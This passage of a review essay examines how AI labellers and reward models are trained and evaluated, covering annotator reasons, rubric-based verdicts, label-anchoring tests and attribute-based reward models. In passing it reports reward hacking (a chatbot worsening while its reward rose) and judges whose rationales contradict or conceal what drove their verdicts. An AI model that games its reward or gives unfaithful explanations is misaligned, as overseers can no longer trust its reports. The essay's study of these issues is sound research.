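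Benchmarks that score only the verdict are a fairer test, because a labeller gets no credit for sounding like an annotator. The larger of the two models that Wang and colleagues trained scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 84.9% and 75.7% for the same model trained on verdicts alone. Using it as a reward model also produced a better chatbot, which scored 69.1% instead of 62.0% on a creative writing benchmark. The chatbot scored 21.2% instead of 19.1% on a set of hard prompts, but that difference is within the margin of error.

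These results are more encouraging than those of Nvidia's earlier experiment, in which training on annotators' justifications didn't help. Wang and colleagues use checklists, which are more structured than those justifications, and base the reward on the points a labeller makes, so the model doesn't have to learn anyone's phrasing.

Lai and colleagues found much the same pattern. When they trained Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they trained it on reasons as well, its accuracy was 76.3% and the mismatched share was 29.2%. They then used both versions to train chatbots, which averaged 59.4 across eight benchmarks with the verdict-only version and 61.7 with the version also trained on reasons.

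They also report that mismatched reasons can predict failures that accuracy doesn't. RRM-32B and the original Qwen3-14B have almost the same accuracy, but a chatbot trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward kept rising. Across seven reward models, the chatbots' average performance correlated more strongly with the share of HelpSteer3 comparisons where the labeller got both the verdict and the reasons right (0.947) than with accuracy alone (0.366).

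Much of that gap comes from RRM-32B. The published scores for the other six models give correlations of 0.90 for verdicts and reasons together and 0.81 for accuracy alone. RRM-32B is the kind of failure the measure should catch, so leaving it out is a little unfair. Even so, the claim that accuracy is a poor guide to later training depends largely on one model.

It isn't clear that the improvement requires human reasons, either. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reasons for most of Lai and colleagues' training data, working from the labels. The labeller trained on these reasons therefore learned from a much stronger model, unlike the one trained on verdicts alone, and that might be enough to explain the difference. Wang and colleagues argue that human annotation will remain necessary because even the best models match so few human points, but Lai and colleagues' results suggest that AI reasons can also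 improve a labeller. Training on human and AI reasons for the same labels would show whether the human reasons add anything.

Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the labeller only for its reasons, not for its verdict. The labeller then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, so it had learned to reproduce annotators' reasons without using them to choose. Rewarding the verdict too discourages open contradictions, but a labeller can still earn the full reward by choosing a winner on one basis and predicting the annotators' criticisms separately.

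## Procedures that derive the verdict from the reasons

An AI labeller that explains its verdict in its own words can leave out what caused it. Developers can instead fix a list of criteria, have the labeller score each response on each criterion, and compute the winner from the scores using a stated rule. In *Prosa*, a benchmark built from Brazilian Portuguese chats, Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026) favour separate criteria because a single overall score obscures the reasoning behind it.

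Suppose a labeller scores each of the two egg responses from 0 to 5 on three criteria, and a program multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each response.

| Criterion | Response A | Response B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Directness | 5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Detail | 1 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total with first weights | 3.8 | 2.4 | | |
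| Total with second weights | 3.0 | 3.2 | | |

A wins with the first weights. Moving 0.2 from correctness to detail makes B win, although the responses and their scores are unchanged.

With the first weights, correctness adds 2.0 to A's lead, directness adds 0.6 and detail subtracts 1.2. If B had scored 5 for correctness, it would have won 4.4 to 3.8, so its low correctness score decided the result. This is a true causal explanation of the final step, obtained without rerunning the labeller.

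But it doesn't explain why B got a 1 for correctness. The labeller may have marked B down for giving the wrong storage time, or it may have marked the whole response down because of the compliment. As *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out, a judge model still interprets each criterion. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict on 78.5% of 2,793 individual criteria. Their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing the judge with ordinary code would help, but this may be possible for only a few criteria. When *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) split the rubrics for three datasets into 75 smaller criteria, the model that edited the rubrics matched none of them to an automatic check.

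Researchers also choose the rule that combines the criteria into a verdict. A weighted sum lets good detail make up for a wrong storage time, which makes little sense for food safety. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) avoided weights when they compared essays in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. They counted one essay as better only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule gives no verdict on the egg question, because A is more correct and B is more detailed.

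### Locking the evidence before scoring

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple tested whether a procedure of this kind resists irrelevant labels, in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, published in May 2026. They used five small open models as judges, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and compared three procedures:

- **Direct verdict:** the model names the better of two summaries and explains its choice in two to four sentences.
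- **Criteria first:** the model evaluates accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before it decides.
- **Locked evidence:** the model writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them, without giving a verdict. It can't edit these notes afterwards. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 per criterion, using only the notes, and adds up the scores with equal weights.

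The researchers built a dataset of 1,000 summaries on subjects from business to mathematics. In most tests, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither was much better than the other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

The models judged the pairs without labels and then with labels that attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older, extractive program. The labels were "true", reversed or replaced by a credible-looking but meaningless badge. A language model wrote both paraphrases, so the "true" label that named the extractive program was false. The table averages the published counts across the five judges. Each cell gives the share of verdicts for the first summary, then the share of ties.

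| Procedure | No labels | "True" labels | Reversed labels | Meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 51%, 0% | 92%, 0% | 86%, 0% | 76%, 0% |
| Criteria first | 14%, 76% | 79%, 14% | 78%, 14% | 58%, 16% |
| Locked evidence | 5%, 89% | 6%, 89% | 6%, 89% | 6%, 89% |

Labels hardly affected the locked procedure but strongly affected the other two, though it is unclear how. A judge that trusts language models should switch to the second summary when the labels are reversed, yet the judges still favoured the first. Perhaps the presence of any label made them pick the first summary, or perhaps the counts don't measure what they appear to. The paper describes the direct procedure's response to reversed labels as strong anchoring in one place and negligible anchoring in another.

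The researchers measured changes in rationales separately. They took cases where reversed labels left the verdict unchanged and compared the rationales written with and without labels. They converted both into embeddings and calculated

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

which is 0 for identical rationales and 1 for opposite ones. The reported averages are 0.75 to 0.81, which the researchers take as evidence of substantial rewriting. But these distances imply cosine similarities of about −0.5 to −0.6, and two texts about the same summaries would normally have a positive similarity. Until someone explains this, the figures deserve little weight.

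A second measure was whether the rationale was closer in meaning to a description of the label the cue favoured. Mistral 7B matched the label in about 43% of these cases and Llama in 25% to 35%, while the other three models matched it in at most 10%.

Other tests give results for each procedure. In one, the judge gave a verdict with the labels reversed, and the researchers then revealed the true labels. In another, they padded a summary with redundant text, and in a third, they rewrote it in a more confident tone. The ranges below cover the five judges.

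| Measure | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed after the reveal | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Rationales that echo the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| Shift towards the confident summary | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Rationales that echo the confidence | 48–67% | 50–70% | 18–26% |

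Asking judges for criteria without locking the evidence made them more susceptible to padding and confidence than doing neither. The researchers suggest that judges give assertive responses higher scores on criteria such as fluency. A list of criteria may also give a judge more respectable ways to describe a preference it already has.

### Whether resisting labels makes a rationale faithful

The locked procedure called 89% of pairs ties. A tie was usually the right answer for these pairs, but a judge that called every pair a tie would also resist every label. The procedure adds up whole-number scores, so two similar summaries can easily get the same total, and a label that slightly changed the judge's opinion might not change any score. To find out whether the notes matter, researchers could have the judge score the summaries in the same way without writing notes first. They would also need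 to show that the procedure still picks the winner when one summary is clearly better. The judges chose a language model's summary over an extractive program's at least 97% of the time, but the paper doesn't report which procedure they used.

Even on unequal pairs, resistance to the labels wouldn't establish that a judge's rationales are faithful. A judge could always prefer the shorter summary and always write about accuracy. Changing the labels would affect neither its verdicts nor its rationales, yet every rationale would be false. Another judge could write "I chose this one because the label credits an expert" and fail the test while being honest. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple call stability under such cues "a practical surrogate" for faithfulness, and a necessary but not sufficient condition for reliable explanations. The example of the honest judge suggests that stability isn't strictly necessary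 for faithfulness, though most developers would still want a judge that ignores the label.

Their formal definition of faithfulness has a related problem. It requires that, once we know the relevant features of the texts, reading the rationale tells us nothing more about the verdict:

P(verdict | features, rationale) = P(verdict | features)

If those features fully determine a judge's verdict, any rationale passes, even a false one. An honest rationale fails if it names the winner and the judge is partly random.

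The locked notes are still useful because a reader can check whether a quoted passage exists and supports the score, but they don't show what made the judge select that passage. The judge could see the labels while writing its notes, so a label could influence which faults it looked for. A developer could more simply remove the labels from the input, but length and tone are harder to remove. The results also come from single runs on one kind of task, without confidence intervals.

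### Reward models built from named attributes

Researchers have built reward models on the same principle. In 2023, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, had a language model rate each response from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as factuality, readability and bias. They added length as a fourteenth and estimated the weights from human labels:

P(A preferred) = σ(λ₁(a₁ − b₁) + λ₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + λ₁₄(a₁₄ − b₁₄))

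Here a and b are the two responses' feature scores and the λ terms are the weights. The researchers had the attribute model choose the best of 16 responses, and Claude 2 compared its choice with a random one of the 16. On prompts from HH-RLHF, the attribute model's choice won 74% of comparisons, against 59% for the choice of a standard reward model built on the same language model and trained on the same data. On a second dataset the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference well within the margin of error.

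The attribute model therefore did no worse on this test and may have done much better. However, the test probably favoured it, because Claude was instructed to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, which are all close to features in the model. A conventional reward model trained on much more data also did better on HH-RLHF, at 83%.

The weights are less informative about the annotators than they look, because they depend on which model scored the features. The human labels came from the same dataset in both cases, but helpfulness had the largest weight, 0.246, when GPT-3.5 did the scoring and only the ninth largest, 0.037, when the smaller Flan-T5 did. The weight for readability was 0.184 with GPT-3.5 and −0.120 with Flan-T5. Many of the features also overlap, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributed.

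Helpfulness alone achieved a win rate of 71%, close to the 74% for all fourteen features. Asking whether a response is helpful is nearly the same as asking whether it is good, so the helpfulness score may contain much of the overall judgement that the method was supposed to break up. Individual scores can also be wrong. GPT-3.5 gave an above-average factuality rating to a response claiming that a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" painted the Mona Lisa in the late 18th century.

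Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced ArmoRM, which scores a response on 19 attributes and weights those scores according to the prompt. Safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and very little for a maths problem. Most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with the verbosity score on a reference dataset.

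ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built from. It gained most on difficult chat comparisons (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4), and lost a little on easy chat (96.9 against 99.4). ArmoRM had additional training on attribute ratings and preference data, so the gain can't be credited to the named attributes alone. A reader can see how much each attribute contributed to a score, but not why the attributes received those scores and weights, because separate neural networks produce them without explanation.

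Later systems preserve this transparency to different degrees. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) also bases its reward on named concepts, and saves money by choosing which concept ratings to request from annotators. It reports learning the concepts more efficiently without losing accuracy in predicting preferences. *PrefPalette* (2025) uses named attributes during training, but feeds them in as hidden representations and drops the attribute predictors once the model is in use. *CDRRM* (2026) writes new criteria for each prompt and gives them to a reward model along with the two responses. A reader can inspect those criteria, but the verdict doesn't have to follow from them, because the model can also use anything else in the text.

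### Asking annotators which features matter

Researchers can also ask people about the criteria or features that make up a preference. CoVal's participants rated criteria after ranking whole responses. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked about features alongside each choice and used the answers to train the reward model.

In the main task, participants chose between mushrooms that differed in six features, such as colour, smell and weight. One group only said which of two mushrooms they preferred. A second group also said which mushroom was better on each feature. A third did both and described in their own words the features that mattered. Training penalised errors in predicting the overall choice and errors in predicting the feature comparisons, with equal weight on each.

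The researchers also treated any feature a participant didn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. Suppose mushroom A has values (0, 1) on two features, B has (10, 2), and someone prefers A because of the first feature. The method swaps the mushrooms' second values and adds a training example in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1), without asking anyone to compare that pair.

In simulations, the full method learned accurate preferences from fewer comparisons than choices alone, especially when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better with human-written descriptions of flight preferences. A study with 36 people, 12 in each group, showed the same pattern. Participants who compared every feature took longer than those who only chose. Those who also described the important features did not take significantly longer, but the groups were too small to rule out a real difference.

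The researchers told participants which features made a mushroom tasty and trained them to calculate its score. The study therefore shows that people can pass on reasons they have been given, and that a reward model can use those reasons. It doesn't test whether people can identify the reasons behind their own preferences.

This matters because the method assumes that features an annotator doesn't mention didn't affect her choice. If she rejects the egg response with the compliment but mentions only the storage time, the method would move the compliment to the other response and record that she still prefers that other response. If the compliment had put her off, that label could be false. Swapping features is also harder in text than in mushrooms, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Asking annotators about features may also change their choices, as requiring a written justification might.

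### When a preference doesn't come in parts

Peng and colleagues say that some preferences may not break down into features. Someone can prefer a football to a basketball without caring about the colour, size or bounciness of balls in general. A reader may likewise find one essay more persuasive because of how its parts work together. If researchers then score the essays on evidence, structure and style and add up the results, they have substituted a new judgement for the one they set out to explain.

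The best evidence for this objection comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. Practising lawyers then scored the work against detailed rubrics and also chose between pairs. Their choices matched the intended order much better than their rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 compared with 0.150, and took less than half the time. AI judges showed the same pattern.

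These results are a serious problem for the rubrics in the study, but they don't show that all criteria must fail. The prompts that created the quality levels may have changed things the rubrics didn't cover. The lawyers also compared two documents in one condition and rated documents against fixed criteria in the other, and people generally find comparison easier. *CriterAlign* (2026) makes a similar point about AI judges, which often score each response separately when they should compare how well the responses satisfy each criterion. A fairer test would have lawyers compare the same pair on each criterion and then combine those answers.

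Splitting a judgement into separate criteria doesn't always reduce agreement with people. On one set of essays, Huynh and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human scores more on four of five criteria (0.45 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on overall quality (0.44). Llama 3.1 70B agreed less on all five criteria (0.49 to 0.56) than on overall quality (0.58). *Agreement Without Alignment* found that clarifying rubrics made AI judges agree more with one another but not with humans.

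Defenders of fixed criteria can accept that the criteria replace the original judgement, because people get a standard that they can read and argue about. Someone who thinks detail should count for less in the egg question can propose a lower weight and recalculate every verdict, which she can't do with a lawyer's sense that one brief is stronger. Yang and colleagues concede that pairwise preferences are harder to audit once researchers have combined them into a ranking. This is a good reason to use criteria where people need to contest a decision, even if this makes the verdicts somewhat less accurate, but people also have to be able to read how the labeller arrives at each score.

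Collecting both kinds of label would also help researchers correct the rubric. If the rubric favours one brief and experienced lawyers keep choosing the other, the rubric may be missing something they value, or the lawyers may be responding to polish that they would agree shouldn't count if someone pointed it out. Researchers could help to distinguish these explanations by reading the pairs where the two methods disagree and changing one feature of a brief at a time.
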